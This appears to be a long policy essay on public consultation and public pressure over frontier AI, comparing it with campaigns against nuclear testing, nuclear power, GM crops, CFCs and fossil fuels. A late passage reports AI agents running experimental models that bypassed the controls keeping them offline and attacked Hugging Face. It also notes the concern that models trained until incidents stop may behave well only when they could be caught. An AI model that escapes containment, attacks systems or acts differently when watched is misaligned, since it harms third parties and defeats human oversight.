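The main objection to all these projects is that they help decide how a model talks but not whether a company builds it, or how fast. This is largely true of the company projects so far. Anthropic's researchers discarded the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a chatbot's constitution couldn't give it that ability. They would presumably have discarded "Don't build a stronger model until this one is safe" for a similar reason. OpenAI's participants chose which of four answers they preferred, with no way to say that they would rather have no new model that year.

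The companies also keep working while people deliberate. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped Anthropic in 2023 and later joined the forum on agents, admits in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that agents are already in use and that decisions are "de facto being made."

Rules on behavior can still matter for safety. If an agent has to ask its user before sending money or deleting files, the user can stop some mistakes. But such a rule doesn't protect anyone from a model that a company uses only internally, or from a competitor that ignores the rule.

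People can also use this method to discuss bigger questions. Snohomish County's residents were able to consider whether their government should use AI at all, and some arrived opposed to any use. A national assembly could consider whether frontier developers should need a license, or what evidence would justify a halt.

A survey in 2025 came closer to this by asking respondents to weigh arguments about regulation. Many were receptive to the claim that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported five AI regulation proposals before Congress, as well as a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

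A company has little reason to ask whether it should stop, especially if its competitors would continue. Governments are more likely to ask. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' assemblies to become part of international AI governance, but no assembly yet has the power to put the question of a halt on the agenda.

Critics also suspect that consultation is mostly for show. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, argues that involving the public would align AI with society's expectations, ease people's anxiety and increase adoption. The last of these aims gives critics some reason to worry, because an organizer who mainly wants higher adoption may not welcome an assembly that recommends using less AI. Aaronson and Moreno note that only 32 percent of people across the wealthy countries of the OECD think their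 government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

A sincere consultation can also achieve nothing. A consultation is easier to judge when the organizer promises beforehand to answer each recommendation and explain any refusal. OpenAI did part of this when it published its data and discussed some of the changes it had rejected. Even a strong promise may fail. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter," but his government later weakened or dropped many of them.

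### Helping legislators who already want to act

Consultation may be most useful to politicians who want to act but don't know what voters would accept. Nate Nehring, the councilmember who sponsored the Snohomish assembly, told KNKX that it would help to know what the public expected. The New Mexico experiment with district surveys suggested that such information can change how legislators vote. An assembly can provide more detail than a survey, such as whether people would still support safety tests if they delayed a useful medical system by a year.

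An assembly can also make a difficult decision safer for politicians. Irish governments avoided the subject of abortion for years. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended legalizing it in a wide range of circumstances, and the following year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had shown legislators that ordinary people could accept a liberal law once they had studied the question. An Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended an assembly on AI. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, repeated the call in *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by his party, Fine Gael, which is in the governing coalition.

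Legislators who want to act can still take advice from people other than the citizens consulted. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI that covers decisions about jobs, housing and health care, and its governor soon wanted it changed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on the law in October 2025, with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The poll also had comparison groups, which make it easier to tell what the discussion changed.

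At about the same time, the governor asked business, education and consumer advocates to negotiate a replacement, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. They agreed unanimously the following March, as StateScoop also reported, and their agreement became the proposal for legislators to consider. The 52 Coloradans had studied the same law, but the governor hadn't asked for their advice and didn't have to respond to them. He could have given them more influence by convening the poll himself and requiring the negotiators to respond to its results.

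## What happened when the public turned against earlier technologies?

In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, argues that technologies as useful as AI almost always spread. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, disagrees and lists cases in which protesters seem to have helped restrain something that governments or companies wanted. For example, Harrison guessed that the nuclear arms treaties of 1987 and 1991 would have been 5 to 15 percentage points less likely without protests. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and had joined AI protests, so the figures are very rough, but Harrison at least treats a movement as one cause among several.

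To learn anything from such a case, we need to know what people believed and whether they were right, how they applied pressure, what changed, and what else could explain the change.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). An American test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive element that collects in bone, was turning up in American wheat and milk. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health. People who feared fallout were closer to the truth, as a government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that it may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

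Opponents of nuclear testing held rallies, bought newspaper advertisements and lobbied politicians. In late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to extend the temporary halt to testing that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun the year before (Boyer, *From Activism to Apathy*, 1984). A US diplomat recalls in ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) that demonstrations were bigger in England. President Eisenhower cared about opinion abroad, and complained to his advisers in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

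The halt ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Both sides also had strategic reasons to sign. President Kennedy wanted to keep other countries, above all China, from getting the bomb, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that West Germany would get it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both men. In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, the historian Wittner gives much of the credit to Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped lead the American campaign against testing. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and helped write the speech that restarted the talks, according to Peace and Health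 Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023).

The treaty left out underground tests because the negotiators couldn't agree on how to check for them. Instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground one looked much like an earthquake. Kennedy would consider as few as five or six inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev would accept only two or three, and later none.

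The United States then carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, almost all of them underground. France and China never signed the test ban treaty, and together they exploded more than 70 weapons in the atmosphere. Public concern in the United States fell anyway. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Boyer thinks people relaxed partly because the treaty looked like progress and partly because they could no longer see the tests. Relations between the superpowers had also improved, so the change of mood was partly reasonable. But the weapons kept improving, and the public that had opposed fallout did little to stop them.

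### The nuclear freeze and the missile treaty of 1987

Fear of nuclear weapons returned around 1980. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying them. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied in New York. Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (2011) cites an April 1982 poll in which 74 percent of Americans favored a freeze by both sides. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* describes a poll from about the same time in which 60 percent supported a freeze but 43 percent had never heard of the movement for one.

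The nuclear freeze never happened. Congress did cut one program, paying for only 50 of the 200 new MX missiles that President Reagan wanted, but the wider buildup continued, and new American missiles arrived in Western Europe at the end of 1983 despite huge protests. Maar argues that Reagan slowed the movement by announcing a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, while politicians who had used the freeze to win votes weakened the freeze proposal in Congress. Even the disarmament group NuclearBan.US argues, in *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, that US nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984 and that the movement nearly died out after Reagan's reelection.

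Yet in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* traces the treaty to the protests. In 1981, as demonstrators filled European streets, Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union gave up the 1,100 it already had. At least one official later said the offer was designed to fail. The Soviet Union turned it down, but Gorbachev later revived the idea, and in February 1987 he dropped a condition that had blocked a deal. He told his colleagues that this was a response to public opinion around the world. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, thought backing out at that point would be "political dynamite."

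Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before the 1984 election and failed to influence policy afterward. Kieninger emphasizes Shultz's patient diplomacy and the trust that grew between the two leaders. American officials had military motives for arms control too. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that later reductions in long-range weapons helped the United States keep its military lead.

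The protests seem to have contributed more to Reagan's offer than to the treaty. The treaty also needed Gorbachev, and Western voters had no say in his rise to power in 1985. But a promise that requires no sacrifice when a leader makes it can be hard to break if the other side later accepts. Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause in AI development is a promise of this kind.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

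On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent just after the accident. That September, about 200,000 people attended an antinuclear rally in New York. Many of the protesters overestimated the harm. The reactor released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. But the protesters were right that the operators had lost control of the reactor.

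Local governments gained a new way to oppose nuclear plants when federal regulators began to require an evacuation plan for the area around each one. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. New York's governor backed the county. The utility finished its Shoreham plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, but the plant closed in 1989 without ever running at full power.

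But the industry's decline had begun before the accident. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they never completed any ordered between those years. Electricity demand had slowed, interest rates had risen and construction costs had soared. Utilities still finished many of the plants they had already begun, so nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from 11 percent in 1980 to 19 percent in 1990.

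Germany is better evidence that the public can end the use of a technology. The Green party grew out of the antinuclear movement of the 1970s. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors, which Harrison says was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, with mass protests at home and the Greens threatening her party in state elections, Merkel reversed that decision. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices.

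Public opposition reduced the use of nuclear power, but that didn't always make people safer. Coal replaced some of the lost nuclear power, and coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. But American regulators and operators also responded to the Three Mile Island accident by improving training and control rooms, which made the remaining plants safer.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

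In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. American genetically modified (GM) soybeans began arriving in Europe the same year. Activists tore up test fields, shoppers complained, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. Between late 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. Harrison reports that only one GM crop is now grown there, on about 0.05 percent of the world's GM farmland.

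Few of the people who rejected GM food understood it well. In a 1999 EU survey, only about a third of respondents correctly rejected the statement that genetically modified tomatoes contain genes but ordinary ones don't. Scientists have found no good evidence that approved GM crops are more dangerous to eat than other crops. Paarlberg, in *Europe Is Sinking Biotech—Again*, calls Europe's rules on GM crops scientifically groundless and fears that Europe is repeating the mistake with gene-edited crops. The journalist Macilwain defended the 2015 bans on growing GM crops in Germany and Scotland as a sensible balance between public consent and scientific evidence. Many campaigners had talked less about risk than about injustice, such as a few companies' control of the food supply, and a better understanding of genetics wouldn't have settled that objection.

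Europeans could easily refuse GM crops because the early ones mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and gave shoppers nothing they would miss. Mistrust left over from mad cow disease also helped the campaigners. Their victory was only partial, because European livestock still eats large quantities of imported GM soy. In the United States, where the same companies met much weaker opposition, GM varieties now make up more than 90 percent of corn and soybeans.

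### Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. They turned out to be right, but at the time nobody had observed the damage. In June 1975 the household products company SC Johnson announced that it had removed the gases from its production lines. Its chief executive said only that the hypothesis "may be possible," according to SC Johnson's *CFCs Out of Aerosol*.

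Other companies followed as customers turned away from sprays. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) shows that US fluorocarbon releases from aerosols fell 41 percent before the federal ban began, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Shoppers weren't the only cause, because companies could see regulation coming and Oregon had already banned such sprays. But Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) emphasize in *There's Money in the Air* that the market moved faster than the federal government.

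European companies kept selling CFC sprays. In the United States, public interest faded once spray cans no longer used CFCs, but refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam used more of them every year. By the mid-1980s, this growth had more than offset the earlier reduction from spray cans.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to cut production of certain CFCs to half of the 1986 level by 1998 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1993). They later agreed to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

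*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) lists consumer boycotts among the causes of the Protocol's success. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke doubts that public opinion drove the policy. In a US poll taken a few months after the Protocol was signed, ozone depletion ranked only 14th among 28 environmental problems.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had a financial reason to support a treaty. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and customers would not switch while CFCs remained legal. Maxwell and Briscoe think this financial interest, together with the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation, shaped the treaty.

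In their account, shoppers still played an indirect role. The fall in aerosol sales left American producers with too much capacity and kept CFC prices low for a decade, so DuPont, the industry's leading company, had less to lose by giving them up. The boycott may have helped to win DuPont over ten years later, though nobody planned that effect.

### Climate change

Widespread concern about climate change has produced results much more slowly. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022, and 89 percent wanted their governments to do more. Several million people joined climate strikes in September 2019. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2024.

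Most people correctly believe that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, although many long confused warming with the hole in the ozone layer. They have voted, marched, sued and changed what they buy. But fossil fuels still supplied about 84 percent of the world's energy when Harrison wrote, and for decades the alternatives cost more. A family could quickly switch deodorants, but could not as quickly replace its furnace, its car and the local power station.

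Protest has sometimes sped up the adoption of climate targets. Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion's campaign helped Britain adopt its 2050 net-zero target one to three years earlier. British emissions had already been falling for years, mostly because gas and then wind replaced coal. Worldwide, the steep fall in solar panel prices during the 2010s may have done more to reduce emissions than any protest, though public pressure had helped create the subsidies that made the panels cheaper.

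### What the cases have in common

| Case | Were the main fears accurate? | Was there a cheap substitute? | Did other countries stop? | What happened to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Largely | Underground tests | The Soviet Union did; France and China didn't | Less fallout, but the arms race continued |
| Nuclear freeze | Yes about war, vague about weapons | No | By treaty, five years after the protests peaked | Fewer missiles; cause disputed |
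| Nuclear power | Exaggerated about Three Mile Island | Coal and gas | Some did | Safer plants, more coal pollution |
| GM crops | Mostly not | Ordinary crops | Mostly not | Little proven danger to reduce |
| Aerosols | Yes, before there was proof | Pumps and other gases | Some soon, most after 1987 | Small fall at first, large one after the treaty |
| Climate change | Broadly | Not for decades | Partly | Still growing |

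The public doesn't seem to need an accurate understanding of a technology to succeed in opposing it. Opponents of GM food won quickly despite knowing little about genes, while people who were right about the climate have waited decades for results. But people's understanding did affect which changes they won. They feared fallout from nuclear weapons and CFCs in spray cans, and they lost interest once those were gone, even though the weapons and other uses of CFCs remained. Similarly, a public that thinks of AI mainly as chatbots may lose interest once chatbots are safer.

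One country's public never forced a rival to stop. Peterson points out that the Soviet government could build weapons without the kind of opposition Reagan faced. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world CFC market while European companies kept selling. Public pressure could change what a government offered its rival, as it did in 1981, but the rival needed its own reasons to accept.

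Restraint was much easier when there was a ready substitute. Regulators began with spray cans because other propellants were available, and left refrigerators for later. Even the test ban fits this pattern, since the military could keep developing weapons through underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition might have defeated the treaty in the Senate, accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing.

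### Why famous successes mislead

Studies of whether protest works tend to cover well-known movements, many of which are well known because they won. If the public turned against 60 technologies and restrained six, someone who studied only those six would find a success rate of 100 percent instead of 10. Harrison looked for examples of restraint in which protest might have mattered, which shows that the public can influence a technology but not how often it does. The sample leaves out the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and the Americans who tried to keep GM corn out of their food.

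A movement can also get credit for a failure caused by a technology's own weaknesses. More than 30 environmental, labor and consumer groups opposed the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, and in 1971 the US Senate cut off its funding. The plane also had severe technical problems and rapidly rising costs, so it might have failed even without the opposition.

### How AI differs

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than hairspray because AI, unlike hairspray, has military value. Armed forces will resist any limit that threatens their own systems. If the Joint Chiefs' behavior in 1963 is a guide, armed forces may accept a rule that limits commercial models but exempts military ones, and the public may then believe it has solved the problem.

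Private companies build frontier models, which makes AI more like GM crops or CFCs than nuclear weapons, and customers can boycott it by cancelling their subscriptions. Companies can also change sides if a rule lets them sell something more profitable, as DuPont did over CFCs, but Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier models that would give AI companies such a reason. A developer might still welcome strict safety rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, but that doesn't mean it would welcome a halt.

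AI is also much more useful to ordinary people than GM soybeans were. Many of ChatGPT's users would miss it. In this respect AI is closer to fossil fuels, which people use every day even though they worry about them.

A treaty on AI would face the same detection problem that kept underground nuclear tests legal. Inspectors can find a huge data center from the air, but they can't tell from above whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Smaller sites that can train capable models would be harder to find.

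Most of these movements also had years to succeed. The test ban came nine years after the ash fell on the fishing boat, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. But frontier AI developers release new models every few months. The ozone layer began to recover after countries stopped making the gases that damaged it, whereas nobody can take back an AI model once the public has downloaded it.

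## Could public pressure make outcomes worse?

Some people who fear advanced AI think a popular movement against it would backfire. Anton Leicht made the fullest case for this in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He objects to funders and campaigners building a movement by recruiting people, organizing them and sending them to pressure politicians. But he credits popular opposition with helping to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and he wants to protect that kind of support.

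Other warnings apply to almost any attempt to tell the public about AI, even a well-run one. Talk of powerful AI might speed up the race to build it, or people might stop listening if no disaster follows.

### Can a movement keep up with the technology?

Leicht argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and that many feel betrayed if the demand changes. Useful AI policy has to change because the technology does. A movement that formed in 2023 might have demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, or limits on models that took more than about 10²⁵ operations to train. Leicht thought either demand would have been unworkable by 2025. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one demand, but they didn't stay together for another cause.

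Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction the way road safety campaigners could count deaths. Counting deaths let those campaigners move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing sight of their purpose. Some apparent victories may do harm. If a company stops releasing its strongest models but keeps using them internally, it may look more careful while outsiders lose the chance to test them.

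Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had partly answered this in 2023. She thought advocates should tell legislators what the public wants a law to achieve and leave the wording to others. She asked for a worldwide halt to the development of frontier models until it is safe to continue, which would make companies prove that their products are safe. That demand doesn't depend on any number of operations, so campaigners could keep making it for ten years.

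But someone still has to write the definitions, and Leicht expects those details to keep changing. Elmore herself warned that if a pause limits computing power while algorithms keep improving, the first large training run afterward could produce a sudden jump in ability. She still thought a pause was worth it. If she was wrong, a movement named after the pause would find it very hard to admit the mistake.

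Experts with modest demands can lose too. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Several frontier developers opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California passed a narrower law the next year, so the campaigners who concluded that moderation gains them nothing went too far. But a reputation for being reasonable wasn't enough to save the stronger bill.

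### Did other causes take over?

Leicht also predicted that a movement would drift away from extreme risks. Few people will march about loss of control, so organizers have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Those recruits may then set the movement's direction.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would ban new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective," share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticized the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective" and for not discussing how to reach an international treaty. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" to describe problems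 such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

The Sanders bill did include one measure that people worried about extinction want, a ban on exporting advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to a later essay by Leicht, pointed this out in a discussion of whether a populist moratorium would leave out export controls.

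Concern about data centers doesn't seem to have displaced concern about losing control of AI. The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose during the same months that opposition to data centers spread. In June 2026, 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters evidently hadn't forgotten the issue, but saying yes to an off switch in a poll takes no effort, so this doesn't show that many would vote on it.

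The local ballot measures dealt with land, water and power, and the Ratepayer Protection Act dealt with electricity costs. But it is hard to say that these issues displaced loss of control as a priority for legislators, because Congress had done very little about loss of control before data centers became a national issue. Alex McCoy argues in Transformer that Congress will listen to whoever has organized, so people worried about safety need allies who care about jobs, surveillance or children.

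McCoy's argument is convincing about who gets a hearing, but less convincing about what they win. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that rules passed for other reasons can make it harder to pass rules against extinction later. One person who worked at PauseAI had expected people who joined over other worries to eventually accept the extinction argument, but decided after about a year that this strategy was a mistake. An alliance can work for someone who fears extinction if she gets a specific clause into the bill, such as a limit on the internal use of dangerous models. If she only adds to the number of supporters, her allies have little reason to insist on that clause in negotiations.

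### Did opinion split by party?

In 2023 Elmore thought the biggest danger of public advocacy was that AI would become a partisan issue. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting the idea because it was his. She also thought AI would become political whatever campaigners did.

Trump ended up on the other side, and by September 2026 Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say that AI was moving too fast. But in June, the AI Policy Institute had found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Republican and Democratic voters seem to differ more in how worried they are about AI than in which policies they want.

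Campaigners probably didn't cause Trump's position, since his administration had sided with much of the industry by the time of the 2025 moratorium fight, but they could still make the division worse. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They judged that AI was not yet strongly polarizing in advanced democracies, and concluded that politicizing it reduces its potential to mobilize people.

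A slogan attacking technology companies could help a Democrat win in Colorado but lose a safety bill the Republican votes it needs in the Senate. Some Democrats who attacked these companies won in November, but each needed only enough votes to win one state or district, while most federal laws need the support of 60 senators.

### Does organized support look fake?

Astroturfing means organizing a campaign from above and presenting it as spontaneous. Leicht thinks senators took the calls against the 2025 moratorium seriously because the anger behind them seemed genuine. A senator who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the much wider mood they may reflect, and they are no longer good evidence of that mood if a foundation paid to recruit them. Leicht adds that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching AI safety groups' funding sources.

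The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to warn people about AI "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money," Transformer reported. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Industry-funded advocacy has the same problem. In 2026, some child safety groups left a coalition on AI and children after learning that OpenAI was funding it, Transformer reported.

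Organizers can reduce this risk by publishing who funds them. The movement against data centers suggests that organized opposition can stay credible, but AI safety funders mostly didn't create that movement, so it doesn't show whether one they built would also stay credible.

### Can a warning speed up the race?

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky described how warning people about AI can backfire. Someone who hears that AI could soon be extremely powerful, and that building it in a hurry would be dangerous, may accept only the first claim because it is easier to understand. They may then rush to help the right country or company build it first. Karnofsky called this the "competition" frame and thought governments were especially drawn to it. In the "caution" frame, by contrast, a race could leave everyone worse off, including the winner.

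This danger is real, since fear of AI helped start OpenAI, and many Americans who worry about AI also want their country to develop it faster than China. But Karnofsky disagreed with people who thought warnings had done more harm than good so far. He wanted campaigners to explain how an AI system could develop dangerous goals and turn on the people who built it, because someone who understands that has much less reason to want to build such a system first. He also wanted them to explain it well enough that a listener could defend the idea in an argument, which is much harder than getting people to repeat that AI is a big deal.

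Karnofsky's warning probably matters less now than it did in 2023, when a defense minister might have learned something new from a speech about the power of AI. By 2026 governments and investors had heard that message many times and were already spending enormous sums, so additional public worry is unlikely to make them hurry. The warning still applies to campaigners who try to win over conservatives by talking about the threat from China.

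### What if the disaster doesn't come?

Others feared in 2023 that the warnings had gained public attention too early. If dangerous AI was still decades away, people in 2028 might laugh at the experts who had talked about extinction. It would then be harder to get the public's attention when the danger was close. One response was that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the concern had been foolish. But people who find AI useful and apparently harmless may decide that the warnings were wrong.

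When a catastrophe that an expert warned about doesn't happen, the expert loses more trust if the warning was more confident. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the expert is right about AI and a 50 percent chance that there is no danger at all. The expert says there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, and five years pass safely. The listener should now put the chance that the expert was right at about 47 percent (0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5)), only slightly lower than before. If the expert had said 95 percent, it would fall to about 5 percent.

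Real listeners don't do this calculation, and many will remember "10 percent" as "soon." Still, campaigners can protect their credibility by admitting that they don't know when the danger will arrive. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less exposed to being proved wrong than it sounds, because the title gives no date and depends on someone building a superintelligence.

So far, events have made the warnings look more credible. In July 2026, AI agents running experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI tools, for more than two days. OpenAI said the models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against the company over its testing and cited at least 80 cyber incidents, according to Jovem Pan's *Califórnia processa OpenAI após 80 incidentes de cibersegurança* ("California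 sues OpenAI after 80 cybersecurity incidents"). None of these incidents came close to causing extinction, but AI systems had escaped their developers' control, as people had warned they might.

Karnofsky worried that after such incidents, developers might train their models until the incidents stopped, and the public might relax. But the training might only have taught the models to behave well when someone could catch them. People who learned to worry from the news may have no reason to keep worrying when the news improves, unless somebody has explained this possibility to them.

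### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. SFist reported in *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) that the bottle set a gate on fire, security staff put out the flames, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building down. According to court filings, his writings warned of humanity's "impending extinction."

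The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis and hadn't meant to hurt anyone (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

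AI safety groups condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) that violence and intimidation "have no place" in the conversation about AI. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI, a group that protests at AI companies' offices, said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there when he learned that it would.

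Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring such people's concerns could also feed resentment, as he believed it did among the English textile workers who smashed machines. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to restrain them.

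One attack can't settle this disagreement, particularly while the suspect's state of mind is in dispute. About a third of American adults, or almost 90 million people, see a high risk of extinction, so fear of it alone very rarely leads to violence. But when so many people hear a frightening message, even a tiny fraction turning violent is a real danger to the people they blame. Campaigners therefore have a good reason to watch their language and moderate their forums, but only a weak reason to stop discussing a risk that AI researchers and company leaders also discuss in public.

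### Do radicals hurt moderates?

Leicht expects the public to blame every AI safety group for the worst behavior of any of them. Research on other movements is more encouraging for moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails on meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

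In one experiment, radical tactics made people like the group using them less but a moderate group slightly more. In a similar experiment on climate groups, average support for the moderate group was about 73 out of 100 when the other group was radical and 69 when it wasn't. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison.

Elmore hoped that demanding a pause would have a related effect, making other safety measures look moderate. The animal rights experiment gives this idea only a little support. When the first group had a radical aim, such as ending all use of animals for food, people identified somewhat more with the moderate group, but their support for it didn't increase. The effect was clearer when the first group used radical tactics.

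Studies of real protests have found broadly similar effects. After the British group Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. But some people who had never felt close to moderate climate groups became less supportive of climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two other studies, in Australia and Britain, in which disruptive protests turned people against the activists but didn't seem to reduce support for the cause.

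AI safety groups may benefit less than these results suggest. Simpson and colleagues showed participants two clearly separate groups, one right after the other, and acknowledge that this may have made participants more likely to contrast them. They also note that a movement's opponents can try to link moderates to radicals. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart, but doubts that people could do this with AI safety groups, which often share funders and staff. PauseAI and Stop AI also have similar names, and Stop AI's founders belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to break the law.

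The experiments also measured what ordinary people think, but an expert group needs officials to be willing to talk to it. Some groups fear for their reputations. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, because recordings had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Transformer reported that Sherman said he regretted the words.

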